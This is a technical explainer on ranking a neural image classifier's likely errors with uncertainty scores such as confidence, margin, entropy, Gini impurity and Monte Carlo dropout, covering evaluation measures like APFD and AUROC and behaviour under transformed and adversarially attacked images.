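# Uncertainty scores for finding misclassified images under transformations and adversarial attacks

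## Finding a classifier's errors with few labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or the digit 7. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of labelled pictures, and all of them make mistakes. A network that gets 93% of ordinary test pictures right can do much worse when the camera tilts or loses focus, or when somebody alters the pictures to fool it. Having a person label every picture is a sure way to find the network's mistakes, but it is usually too expensive.

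Uncertainty scores take little computation and help decide which images people should check. A classifier produces a probability for each class, and a short formula turns those probabilities into one number that is high when the classifier is uncertain. People then check the images with the highest scores first. This works well on ordinary images. It is harder on rotated, blurred or attacked images, because the probabilities come from the same network that the change has disrupted.

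The probabilities arise in the last step of the network. For each class i the final layer computes a real number z_i, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), for C classes.

If three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

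Doubling every logit leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. The formula does not ensure that predictions made with 0.98 confidence are right 98 times in 100. It also has no option for "none of these". Demir (2024) points out in *Enhancing DNN Test Data Selection Through Uncertainty-Based and Data Distribution-Aware Approaches* that a ten-class model puts any picture into one of its ten classes, whatever the picture shows.

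### The selection task

Labels are the bottleneck in finding a classifier's errors. Images are abundant and easy to collect, but people have to supply the right answers (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, 2019). A program that could supply them would make the neural network unnecessary. Labeling ImageNet, a collection of millions of images in more than 20,000 categories, took over 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years (Feng, Wan and colleagues, *DeepGini*, 2019). Medical images require specialists, and careful projects pay several annotators to cross-check each label (Li, Chen and colleagues, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, 2026). Computation takes very little time by comparison. *DeepGini* reports ranking the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 0.45 seconds.

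A tester has n unlabelled images and can pay for only k labels, with k well below n. The goal is to choose k images that include as many errors as possible, meaning images that the model under test misclassifies. The expected number of errors in the chosen set is the sum of the images' probabilities of being misclassified, so the best choice would be the k images with the highest probabilities. These probabilities are unknown, so the tester uses an uncertainty score in their place.

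The score only has to rank misclassified images ahead of correctly classified ones. It can do this even when the model's confidence is far too high on every image. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) therefore treats ranking as a separate property from calibration, which is whether predictions with a stated confidence of 90% are correct 90% of the time.

Demir illustrates how much the labeling order matters with an example. If a model misclassifies 20 of 100 images, finding ten of those errors takes about 50 labels in random order, but only ten with a perfect ranking.

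Researchers throughout this literature count every misclassified image as a separate fault, a convention that Weiss and Tonella (2022) state openly in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. Forty misclassified images with a single cause therefore count as forty faults. This is fine for estimating how much labelling effort a score saves, but it can overstate how many different ways a model fails.

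Before modern neural networks, software testers already ran the test cases most likely to fail first, and pattern recognition had the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline doubtful cases and dates from C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s. Byun and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2019, ranking images by softmax output, by an uncertainty estimate from repeated passes with dropout, and by "surprise", the distance between an image's internal activations and those of the training data. Feng and colleagues proposed DeepGini, which uses the Gini impurity of the softmax probabilities. They compared it with neuron coverage, an adaptation of code coverage that measures how much of the network a test input activates, and found that some coverage-based orders did worse than chance. Weiss and Tonella then repeated the DeepGini study with 32,200 trained models and added even simpler scores,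 which performed comparably. By 2026, Li and colleagues were comparing their new method with 23 others on clean, corrupted and attacked inputs.

### Transformed and attacked images

An image transformation changes how a picture looks but not what it shows. Demir separates changes to pixel values, such as brightness, from affine transformations, which move the pixels around; rotation is the standard case. Both imitate things that happen to real cameras, such as being mounted crookedly on a self-driving car. A cat rotated by fifteen degrees is still a cat, so the original label carries over. An experimenter can therefore turn a labelled test set into thousands of harder pictures without paying anyone to label them. The experimenter computes the uncertainty scores without using the labels, then uses the labels to count how many errors the ranking caught. Some transformations do make the original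 label wrong, such as turning a 6 upside down, which makes it a 9.

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, computed to make the model err. The perturbation budget, epsilon, limits the size of the change. If epsilon is small enough, a person sees the same object in the attacked image as before, so the original label still applies, but the model may classify the picture differently. Byun and colleagues mention a picture that looks just like an ostrich to people but that a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence.

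An attacker typically uses the model's own computations to alter an image, so attacked images depend on the target model in a way that blurred images do not. Weiss and Tonella object to using attacked images in comparisons, partly because this dependence means the results may not carry over to the images a deployed system normally receives. They used corrupted images instead. Their objection seems right for estimating everyday performance, but it matters much less when the concern is an actual attacker.

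Transformations and adversarial attacks both produce a distribution shift, a difference between the data the model learned from and the data it now receives. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes label-preserving shifts, such as rotation and blur, from shifts that introduce classes absent from the training data. The model misclassifies every image from a new class because it can only choose among the classes it was trained on. Under a label-preserving shift, it still classifies some images correctly, and the ranking has to separate those from the errors.

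### Detecting errors is not detecting attacks

A model can still classify an attacked picture correctly if the attack fails, and it also misclassifies some unaltered pictures. Detecting altered pictures is therefore not enough to find a classifier's errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, half are attacked, and the model misclassifies 300 of the 500 attacked images and 40 of the 500 untouched ones. A perfect attack detector would rank all 500 attacked images first. Someone who could label only 340 images, exactly the total number of errors, would have to choose roughly at random among those 500. They would find about 204 errors, and the other 136 images they labeled would be correctly classified. They would miss the 40 errors on untouched images, which are all in the second half of the ranking.

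Jaeger and colleagues describe the same gap as one between two labels. The failure label marks whether the classifier was wrong, and the outlier label marks whether the input came from outside the usual distribution, regardless of the classifier's prediction. They argue that many papers state failure detection as their goal but measure outlier detection, which rewards a score for not flagging errors on ordinary inputs. They add that the outlier label is hardly even well defined for label-preserving shifts. For example, it is unclear how far a photograph must be rotated before it counts as an outlier, but clear whether the classifier got it wrong.

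### How to measure a ranking

Precision at a budget is the share of errors among the k pictures that people label, and it is the measure a testing team cares about most directly. Random selection has an expected precision equal to the model's error rate, so a precision of 0.5 is about six times what chance would give when 8% of the pictures are errors, but no better than chance when half are. If k exceeds the total number of errors m, even a perfect ranking has a precision of only m/k. Li and colleagues therefore divide the number of errors found by the smaller of k and m, a variant called test-relative coverage.

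Precision describes one budget. APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, covers all of them at once. Plot the share of errors found against the share of pictures labelled, and APFD is the area under the curve. With m errors among n pictures, and o_i for the rank of the i-th error in the queue,

APFD = 1 − (o_1 + … + o_m)/(nm) + 1/(2n).

Apart from the small last term, this is one minus the ratio of the errors' average rank to the queue's length. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

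AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

Two scores can tie on both of these averages and still find different numbers of errors when a tester can label only a few images. Suppose that two of ten images are misclassified. One score ranks them 1st and 6th, and another ranks them 3rd and 4th. The ranks add up to 7 in both cases, so both scores have an APFD of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.75. If the tester labels the top two images, the first score finds one error and the second finds none. If the tester labels the top four, the first score still finds one, but the second finds both.

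The risk-coverage curve comes from selective classification, where the model answers when it is sure and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes the risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the probability of acceptance. If the score is good, lowering the coverage should lower the risk.

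The same ranking can be used to find errors by labelling the most uncertain images first. Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. A threshold on softmax entropy accepted 84.82% of the images, with an error rate of 2.05% among them, or about 174 errors. The other 534 or so errors were among the 1,518 rejected images. Labelling only those images would find three quarters of all errors at a precision of about 0.35, five times the base rate.

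Many studies summarize the curve by its area, AURC, which averages the selective risk over all coverages. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the primary measure. Two years later, three of them co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argues against AURC because it puts excessive weight on the most confident errors. An error at position j in the order of acceptance adds 1/k to the selective risk at every cut-off k from j onward. In a set of 10,000, an error at the first position therefore weighs about 14 times as much as one in the middle, compared with twice as much in APFD.

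In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC because of a handful of confident errors. The images behind those errors turned out to be ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC is therefore an awkward measure for comparing scores, since a few bad labels can shift it substantially.

### What the error rate does to the numbers

APFD can be misleading, especially for attacked images. It changes with the error rate even when the quality of the ranking stays the same, and attacks raise the error rate.

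A perfect ranking puts the m errors at ranks 1 to m, which add up to m(m + 1)/2. The formula then gives 1 − (m + 1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1 − m/(2n), the highest possible score. This maximum is 0.96 with 8% errors and 0.75 with 50% errors. The worst ranking, with every error at the end, scores m/(2n).

AUROC has no such ceiling, and converting one into the other takes a count of pairs. The i-th error stands at rank o_i with i − 1 other errors ahead of it, hence with o_i − i correct predictions ahead of it. Each of those is a pair in the wrong order. Adding them up over all errors gives o_1 + … + o_m − m(m + 1)/2 wrong pairs, out of m(n − m) pairs in all. AUROC is one minus that fraction. Expressing the sum of ranks through APFD and simplifying leaves

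AUROC = (APFD − m/(2n)) / (1 − m/n).

Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. Since the possible values run from m/(2n) to 1 − m/(2n), that rescaling is exactly this formula, and their normalised figure is an AUROC under another name. Byun and colleagues do something that sounds similar, dividing the area under the curve by the area under the ideal curve, and it behaves quite differently. Here is what happens to a ranking whose AUROC stays fixed at 0.90:

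| Error rate | Highest possible APFD | APFD at AUROC 0.90 | APFD divided by its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.96 | 0.868 | 0.904 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.911 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.933 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.967 |

If a stronger attack raises a model's error rate from 8% to 50% and the ranking stays exactly as good, APFD still drops from 0.868 to 0.70, while the ratio rises. The error rates are therefore needed to interpret a difference in APFD between a clean set and an attacked one, or between a mild attack and a severe one. Li and colleagues find lower APFD on shifted data and attribute it to the shift making the model worse at capturing the features. That may explain most of the drop, but if the shift adds errors, the higher error rate also accounts for some of it. Only an APFD of 0.5 can be interpreted without the error rate, because it always converts to an AUROC of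 0.5, which means the score orders the images no better than chance.

Byun and colleagues tested four digit classifiers on a new set of digits and noticed that prioritization worked better for the more accurate models. Their ratio was 94.8% for a model with 95.7% accuracy and 87.9% for one with 72.9% accuracy. Converting these ratios to AUROC gives about 0.95 and 0.86, which confirms that the less accurate model ranked its errors worse. The gap is somewhat larger in AUROC than in the published ratios.

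Traub and colleagues include the error rate in their measure because they care how many errors get past the system. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, rather than accepted inputs, and take the area under the resulting curve. By their formula, this area equals the error rate times (1 − APFD), so researchers in selective classification and software testing are computing nearly the same quantity. At an AUROC of 0.90, the area is 0.011 with 8% errors and 0.15 with 50%. The area is a sensible measure for judging a whole system, but AUROC is cleaner for judging a score on a given model and set of images.

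Even AUROC needs care when a method alters the model. Switching on dropout, for example, changes some predictions and therefore the set of errors to find. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that makes the classifier worse could raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that risk-coverage curves have the opposite bias, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve can lie lower even if it is no better at separating its errors from its correct predictions. The remedy is to report accuracy alongside both measures.

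### Two ways a ranking decays

Some drops are real, and they have two causes. The first is that correct predictions can become uncertain. A model may still classify a blurred image correctly but spread its probability over several classes, which ranks the image ahead of actual errors. The second is that errors can become confident. A confident error is a wrong prediction with a high softmax probability, so every score that depends on those probabilities ranks it late.

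AUROC can be the same whether correct predictions become too uncertain or errors become too confident, but the two problems affect a tester very differently. For example, a tester might label 1,000 images, 100 of them misclassified, in order from most to least uncertain. If 100 correct predictions rank first, followed by all the errors, AUROC is 0.89. It is also 0.89 if 89 errors rank first and the other 11 rank last. With 100 labels, the tester finds no errors in the first case and 89 in the second. With 200 labels, the tester finds all 100 errors in the first case but still only 89 in the second, because the other 11 are the last images to be labelled.

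Crowding at the front wastes labels, but a larger budget makes up for this. Confident errors are a more serious safety problem because no realistic budget reaches them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives evidence that shifts produce such errors. It reports experiments with sheared, rotated and translated versions of a two-dimensional toy dataset, and with cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would have achieved, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

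Weiss and Tonella argue that an attack that changes an image only enough to cause a misclassification typically leaves the other classes with fairly high probabilities, so the error is easy to find. Attacks can also cause errors with high confidence, such as the ostrich classified as a panda at 99%, which are harder to find with uncertainty scores.

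## Confidence, margin, entropy and Gini impurity

A classifier produces its class probabilities in a single pass over an image, and the four most common uncertainty scores are short formulas applied to those probabilities. The formulas differ in how many of the probabilities they use. Write a for the largest probability, b for the second largest, and Σ for a sum over all classes:

| Score | Formula | Probabilities used | Which images to label first |
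|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 − a | the largest | highest values |
| Margin | a − b | the two largest | lowest values |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ p_i log p_i | all | highest values |
| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ p_i² | all | highest values |

1 − a is the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction is wrong, and the margin is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Gini impurity is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the model's probabilities would differ. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) generalises Gini impurity so that some pairs of classes can count as more different than others.

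Entropy and Gini impurity are both averages over the classes, weighted by probability. Entropy averages −log p, and Gini averages 1 − p. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, −log p rises from 0.69 to 4.6 (using natural logarithms), while 1 − p rises only from 0.50 to 0.99. A long tail of unlikely classes therefore adds much more to entropy than to Gini. Demir describes Gini as similar to entropy but simpler to calculate. It is simpler because it needs no logarithm, but the two scores can order images differently.

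None of the four scores depends on which classes hold the probability. An image classified as 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog gets the same score as one classified as 0.6 cat and 0.4 truck, although confusing a cat with a truck would be a much stranger mistake. Dadalto and colleagues raise this objection to entropy and Gini, and a more serious one, that both scores are very low when a model is confidently wrong. Confidence and margin have the same two weaknesses.

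The names of these scores vary a lot between papers. Confidence is also called maximum softmax probability, maximum class probability and softmax response. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, call it "max margin", although it involves no difference between classes. Some separately named scores are also equivalent to older ones. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show that the DOCTOR method's two detectors, when they use only the model's outputs, rank images exactly as Gini and confidence do. The DOCTOR paper had reported different results for confidence and its equivalent detector. Cattelan and Silva suspect that its experiments used too few thresholds to measure either one precisely.

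### With two classes, all four scores give the same order

When there are only two classes, the probabilities are a and 1 − a, with a at least 0.5, so every score is a function of a alone:

- The confidence score is 1 − a, which falls as a rises.
- The margin is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which rises with a, so uncertainty falls.
- Entropy is −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a). Its derivative is log((1 − a)/a), which is negative for every a above 0.5.
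- Gini impurity is 1 − a² − (1 − a)² = 2a(1 − a). Its derivative is 2 − 4a, which is also negative above 0.5.

By all four scores, an image is therefore more uncertain exactly when a is smaller. The scores rank images in the same order, so they give the same APFD, AUROC and number of errors found at every budget. An experiment on two-class data, such as tumour against no tumour, will find identical error counts for Gini and entropy, apart from rounding and the handling of ties, so it cannot show which score is better.

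### With more classes, they can all disagree

Three probability vectors are enough to make every score give a different order:

- p = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05)
- q = (0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15)
- r = (0.55, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09)

They can come from one six-class model if the missing classes in p and q have probabilities close to zero.

| Score | p | q | r | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
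| 1 − confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | q, p, r |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.46 | p, q, r |
| Entropy | 0.856 | 1.288 | 1.412 | r, q, p |
| Gini impurity | 0.545 | 0.695 | 0.657 | q, r, p |

Margin ranks p first because its top two classes are nearly tied, and the third class's low probability doesn't affect the score. Entropy reverses the order. It ranks r first because r spreads 0.45 over five other classes, and these small probabilities together outweigh the effect of r having the largest margin. Gini gives small probabilities less weight, so q moves ahead of r.

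A tester who can afford one label would check p under margin, r under entropy, and q under confidence or Gini.

### The argument for confidence

There is a good theoretical reason to choose q. Suppose the model's probabilities were correct, so that among all images just like this one, a share p_i belonged to class i. The model predicts the class with probability a, so it would be wrong with probability 1 − a. Ranking by 1 − a would then rank images by their true chance of error, which is the best possible order for every budget. Another score could find more errors in a particular batch by chance, but none could find more on average.

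Cattelan and Silva trace the result to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the reject option. This result is why confidence is the usual baseline. In the example, the chances of error would be 0.55 for q, 0.50 for p and 0.45 for r. A tester using entropy would check r first, even though it is the image the model is most likely to have classified correctly.

Entropy can mislead here because it measures how uncertain the label is overall, while the tester only wants to know whether the top guess is wrong. In a ten-class model, an image whose probability is split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and so does an image with confidence 0.865 whose remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes. Entropy would rank the two equally, even though, if the probabilities were accurate, the model would be wrong half the time on images like the first and 13.5% of the time on images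 like the second.

No trained network outputs the true probabilities, but part of the argument still holds because confidence only has to put the images in the right order. If a model's real chances of error on three images are 2%, 20% and 60%, it could output 0.1%, 1% and 10% and still rank them correctly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* defines the loss from bad ordering, or ranking error, as the accuracy on the best possible set of accepted images minus the accuracy on the equally large set accepted using the score.

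Good calibration does not guarantee a small ranking error. A model with 0.9 confidence on every image and 90% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would rank images no better than chance. The optimality argument requires probabilities that are correct for each image, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

Once the order is wrong, the argument gives no reason to prefer any of the four scores. In a group of images that all have confidence 0.6, margin will find errors that confidence misses if the network errs more often when one other class has the remaining 0.4. Entropy will do so if errors are more common when the 0.4 is spread over several classes. Which of these happens depends on the network and has to be determined by experiment.

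### How the scores compare when the probabilities are off

Cattelan and Silva ran such experiments on 84 pretrained classifiers for ImageNet, in its common version with 1,000 classes. They set aside 5,000 labelled images for tuning and measured error detection on another 45,000. Two of their models show how different the outcomes can be. VGG16 is an older and less accurate network, and they picked EfficientNet-V2-XL because an earlier benchmark had found its confidence unusually poor at detecting errors. The figures are AUROC:

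| Score | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.866 | 0.773 |
| Margin | 0.860 | 0.799 |
| Entropy | 0.856 | 0.689 |
| Gini impurity | 0.865 | 0.767 |
| Margin between the two largest logits | 0.848 | 0.860 |

On VGG16, the results fit the theory well, with confidence performing best and the other scores close behind. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, confidence is mediocre and entropy is much worse, while the difference between the top two logits performs very well. Although this model is accurate, no cut-off on raw confidence could reduce the error rate among accepted images to 2%.

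Cattelan and Silva's explanation is that such models give too much probability to classes that are plainly wrong, which makes them underconfident. In a related network, EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the probability of the second-ranked class. Each of these 900 classes has a negligible probability, but their total lowers the confidence by an amount that has little to do with whether the prediction is right. Entropy is affected most because it gives small probabilities the most weight, while the logit margin ignores them.

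The same pattern appears across all 84 models. Cattelan and Silva rescaled AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one, and counted an improvement over confidence only if it exceeded 0.01. On average, margin improved on confidence by 0.020, and the logit margin improved on it by 0.055. Entropy and Gini did not pass the 0.01 threshold on any model. So on ImageNet, when confidence was flawed, using fewer of the probabilities helped, but using all of them did not.

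Cattelan and Silva found that models with very high confidence tended to rank their errors well, while the models that needed fixing had flatter probabilities. They had expected overconfidence to be the cause of bad rankings. They now suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network towards about 0.9 for the right class instead of 1.

### Temperature scaling can change the order

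Temperature scaling, the standard fix for badly calibrated probabilities, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class doesn't change.

Temperature scaling can change the order of images by confidence when there are more than two classes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state that it improves calibration "without changing the ranking" of confidence, but this is true only for two classes.

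To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's exponential. If d_j is the distance from the top logit down to rival j, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j/T)), with the sum over the rivals.

With two classes, temperature cannot change the order of the images, because the image with the larger d always has the higher confidence. With more classes, the order can change, because the sum can include a few close rivals and many distant ones, which temperature affects differently.

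Suppose image A has one rival class with a logit 1 below the top logit, and image B has five rival classes, each with a logit 2 below the top. All other classes have logits low enough to ignore.

| Temperature | Confidence of A | Confidence of B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 | 1/(1 + 5e⁻²) = 0.60 | B |
| 0.5 | 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 | 1/(1 + 5e⁻⁴) = 0.92 | A |

At temperature 1, B's five distant rival classes have more total probability than A's single close one. Halving the temperature doubles all the distances, which reduces the probability of B's rivals much more than that of A's. The two images swap places in the confidence ranking at T = 1/ln 5, about 0.62. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a separate example with three images, also labelled A, B and C, and four classes. From most to least confident, the images rank A, B,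 C at temperature 1; B, A, C at 0.3; and A, C, B at 3.

As the temperature approaches zero, only the top two classes affect confidence, and it ranks images by the logit margin. This is why a low temperature helps with EfficientNet-V2-XL. Choosing the temperature that gave the best ranking raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.773 to 0.861, practically the same as the logit margin's 0.860. The usual method, choosing the temperature that best fits the probabilities to the labels, raised it only to 0.811. On VGG16, neither choice made a noticeable difference.

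Dividing every logit by T doesn't change how the logit margin ranks images, because it divides every margin by T. The ratio a/b gives the same ranking, because it equals the exponential of the logit margin. Demir describes a test selection method that uses this ratio to find images near the boundary between two classes.

High temperatures can make errors harder to detect. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that dividing the logits of trained networks by about 15 lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs. Most of the drop came between temperatures of 1 and 10, and the AUROC then levelled off. This makes sense because the exponential is almost a straight line at high temperatures, so raising the temperature further shrinks all the differences by the same factor without reordering much.

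*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives the correct algebra for such swaps but argues that they should be very rare, since two images tie only at isolated temperatures. This seems to understate the effect, because two images that tie at a temperature of 0.62 are still swapped at 0.5. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. Still, in its experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration and left the ranking largely unchanged. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and on how far the temperature moves. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) takes the safe course of reporting risk-coverage results separately for raw and scaled probabilities.

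### ShiftGuard: when the scores nearly coincide

The disagreements so far come from hand-picked vectors and models with 1,000 classes. They can almost disappear on a well-trained model with ten classes. The clearest case is ShiftGuard, in which Gogulapati tested whether a third signal could improve on confidence and entropy.

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, trained from scratch on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The third signal was a feature distance, computed from the 512 numbers that the network produces for each image just before its final layer. Gogulapati averaged these numbers over the correctly classified images of each class to get a typical point for the class, then measured how far each new image lay from the typical point of its predicted class. Gogulapati hoped that misclassified images would lie farther away, including some that the probabilities did not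 reveal.

Gogulapati compared five scores: confidence, entropy, the distance, a combination of confidence and entropy, and a combination of all three. A logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum that predicts errors, produced each combination from 1,000 separate labelled images. The table counts how many of the network's 708 errors on the 10,000 test images a tester would find by labelling the most uncertain images first:

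| Score | AUROC | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9230 | 425 | 610 | 665 | 700 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 427 | 610 | 665 | 700 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 426 | 609 | 665 | 700 |
| Distance | 0.8224 | 247 | 439 | 551 | 660 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 422 | 537 | 597 | 674 |

Confidence and entropy are interchangeable here. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores order all images identically, rounds to 1.000. Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times to estimate how much AUROC differences vary by chance, and the 95% interval for entropy minus confidence was −0.00002 to 0.00067. Even if the difference is real, it amounts to about two errors in the first 1,000 images labelled.

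The near-identity follows from how sure the model was. Its average confidence was 0.981 on the images used to fit the combinations, although only 92.4% of its predictions there were right. Write u for 1 − a, the probability left over after the top class. With ten classes and u = 0.01, the other scores have little room to vary:

- Gini impurity is 0.0198 if the leftover all goes to one rival and 0.0199 if it is spread evenly over nine. It is practically equal to 2u.
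- Entropy ranges from 0.056 to 0.078. The higher value is about what an image with u = 0.015 gets if its leftover all goes to one rival.
- One minus the margin is u plus the runner-up's probability, so it lies between 1.1u and 2u.

Two confident images can therefore swap places in the ranking only if their leftover probabilities are within a factor of about two of each other. In a very confident model, these can range from less than a millionth to more than a half, so a factor of two moves an image only a short way. There is much more room for reordering at u = 0.5, where entropy can be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.79, depending on how the model divides the other half of the probability.

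A rank correlation over the whole test set therefore mostly describes the confident images at the back of the queue, which a tester may never label. The images at the front are the ones the scores could order differently. In this experiment, each score still ranked nearly the same number of errors at the front, probably in part because many of the mistakes were close to two-class problems. The network mistook 67 dogs for cats and 66 cats for dogs, together 19% of its errors. If nearly all the probability is on cat and dog, the two-class result applies and every score gives almost the same order.

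### Why the feature distance did not help

Misclassified images were farther on average from their class's typical point than correctly classified ones (0.71 against 0.56). But distance was much worse than confidence at identifying errors, and adding it to confidence and entropy lowered AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049).

The harm varied with the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, the three-signal combination found 422 errors, almost as many as entropy. With 2,000, it found 73 fewer than entropy. Gogulapati proposes, without testing it directly, that most images are packed into a narrow band of very high confidence, where tiny differences still help identify which predictions are wrong. A distance term of ordinary size would swamp those differences and shuffle the images in the band. The logistic regression would not prevent this, because its objective is to predict error probabilities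 well rather than to rank errors well. By the most common measure of calibration, the three-signal combination gave slightly better error probabilities than the two-signal one, but it ranked errors clearly worse.

The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate among accepted images. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep this rate below 5%, with 95% confidence that the bounds held simultaneously for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Even a threshold that accepts no errors needs at least 171 accepted images to meet this standard. With 250 labelled images for testing thresholds, entropy had a threshold that passed and accepted 71% of the test set, while neither the distance nor the three-signal combination had one. With 1,000 labelled images, the three-signal combination accepted 81% and entropy 85%.

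These results come from one training run of one network on one dataset. The distance was deliberately simple and ignored correlations between the 512 numbers, so more elaborate distances might do better. Despite the name ShiftGuard, all the images were clean. A rotation or blur that lowers the model's confidence would move more images into the range where the leftover probability is large, and the choice between the four scores can matter more there.

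## Scores from repeated passes with dropout

A single pass through the network doesn't show how much the predicted probabilities depend on particular neurons. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network tens of times, switching off different neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. The extra computation is only worthwhile if it finds misclassified images to which a single pass assigns relatively high confidence.

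### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, a program sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. People normally switch dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Draw a random mask that switches off some of the neurons, for example 35% of them.
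2. Run the image through the masked network and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat with new masks until there are T sets of probabilities.
4. Average the T sets, class by class.

Leaving dropout on can change the predicted class, so a tester has to decide which of the two predictions to test.

The theory behind the method is Bayesian. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and ideally a prediction would average over all of them. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, treat each random mask as an approximate sample from these settings. The approximation is rough partly because every masked network is a variant of the same trained network, and networks that reached a different solution in training might disagree with all of these variants.

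### The scores

Write p_t for the probabilities from pass t, p̄ for their average and H for entropy. Smith and Gal discuss five scores:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | total uncertainty |
| Average entropy | mean of H(p_t) over the passes | uncertainty within single passes |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − mean of H(p_t) | disagreement between passes |
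| Softmax variance | variance of each class's probability over the passes, averaged over classes | disagreement between passes |
| Variation ratio | share of passes that do not predict the most common class | disagreement about the predicted class |

A sixth option is to use the largest value of p̄ as a confidence score. By definition, predictive entropy is the sum of average entropy and mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged distribution is at least the average entropy of the individual distributions.

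Researchers often describe average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More training data should reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information also estimates how much the image's true label would reveal about the network's weights.

The variation ratio is the coarsest score, because it ignores the probabilities and counts only predicted classes. If 1% of masks would change the prediction for an image, there is a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 passes all predict the same class. The image then gets the same score as every other image on which the passes agreed.

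### An example with two passes

Suppose a two-class model runs twice on each of three images, A, B and C. It gives A the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) both times, B (0.99, 0.01) and then (0.01, 0.99), and C (0.99, 0.01) and then (0.95, 0.05).

| Image | Average probabilities | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
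| B | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.2401 |
| C | (0.97, 0.03) | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |

Predictive entropy gives A and B the same score because it uses only the average prediction. Mutual information gives B a higher score because the two passes predict different classes for B, while both passes on A rate the two classes as about equally likely.

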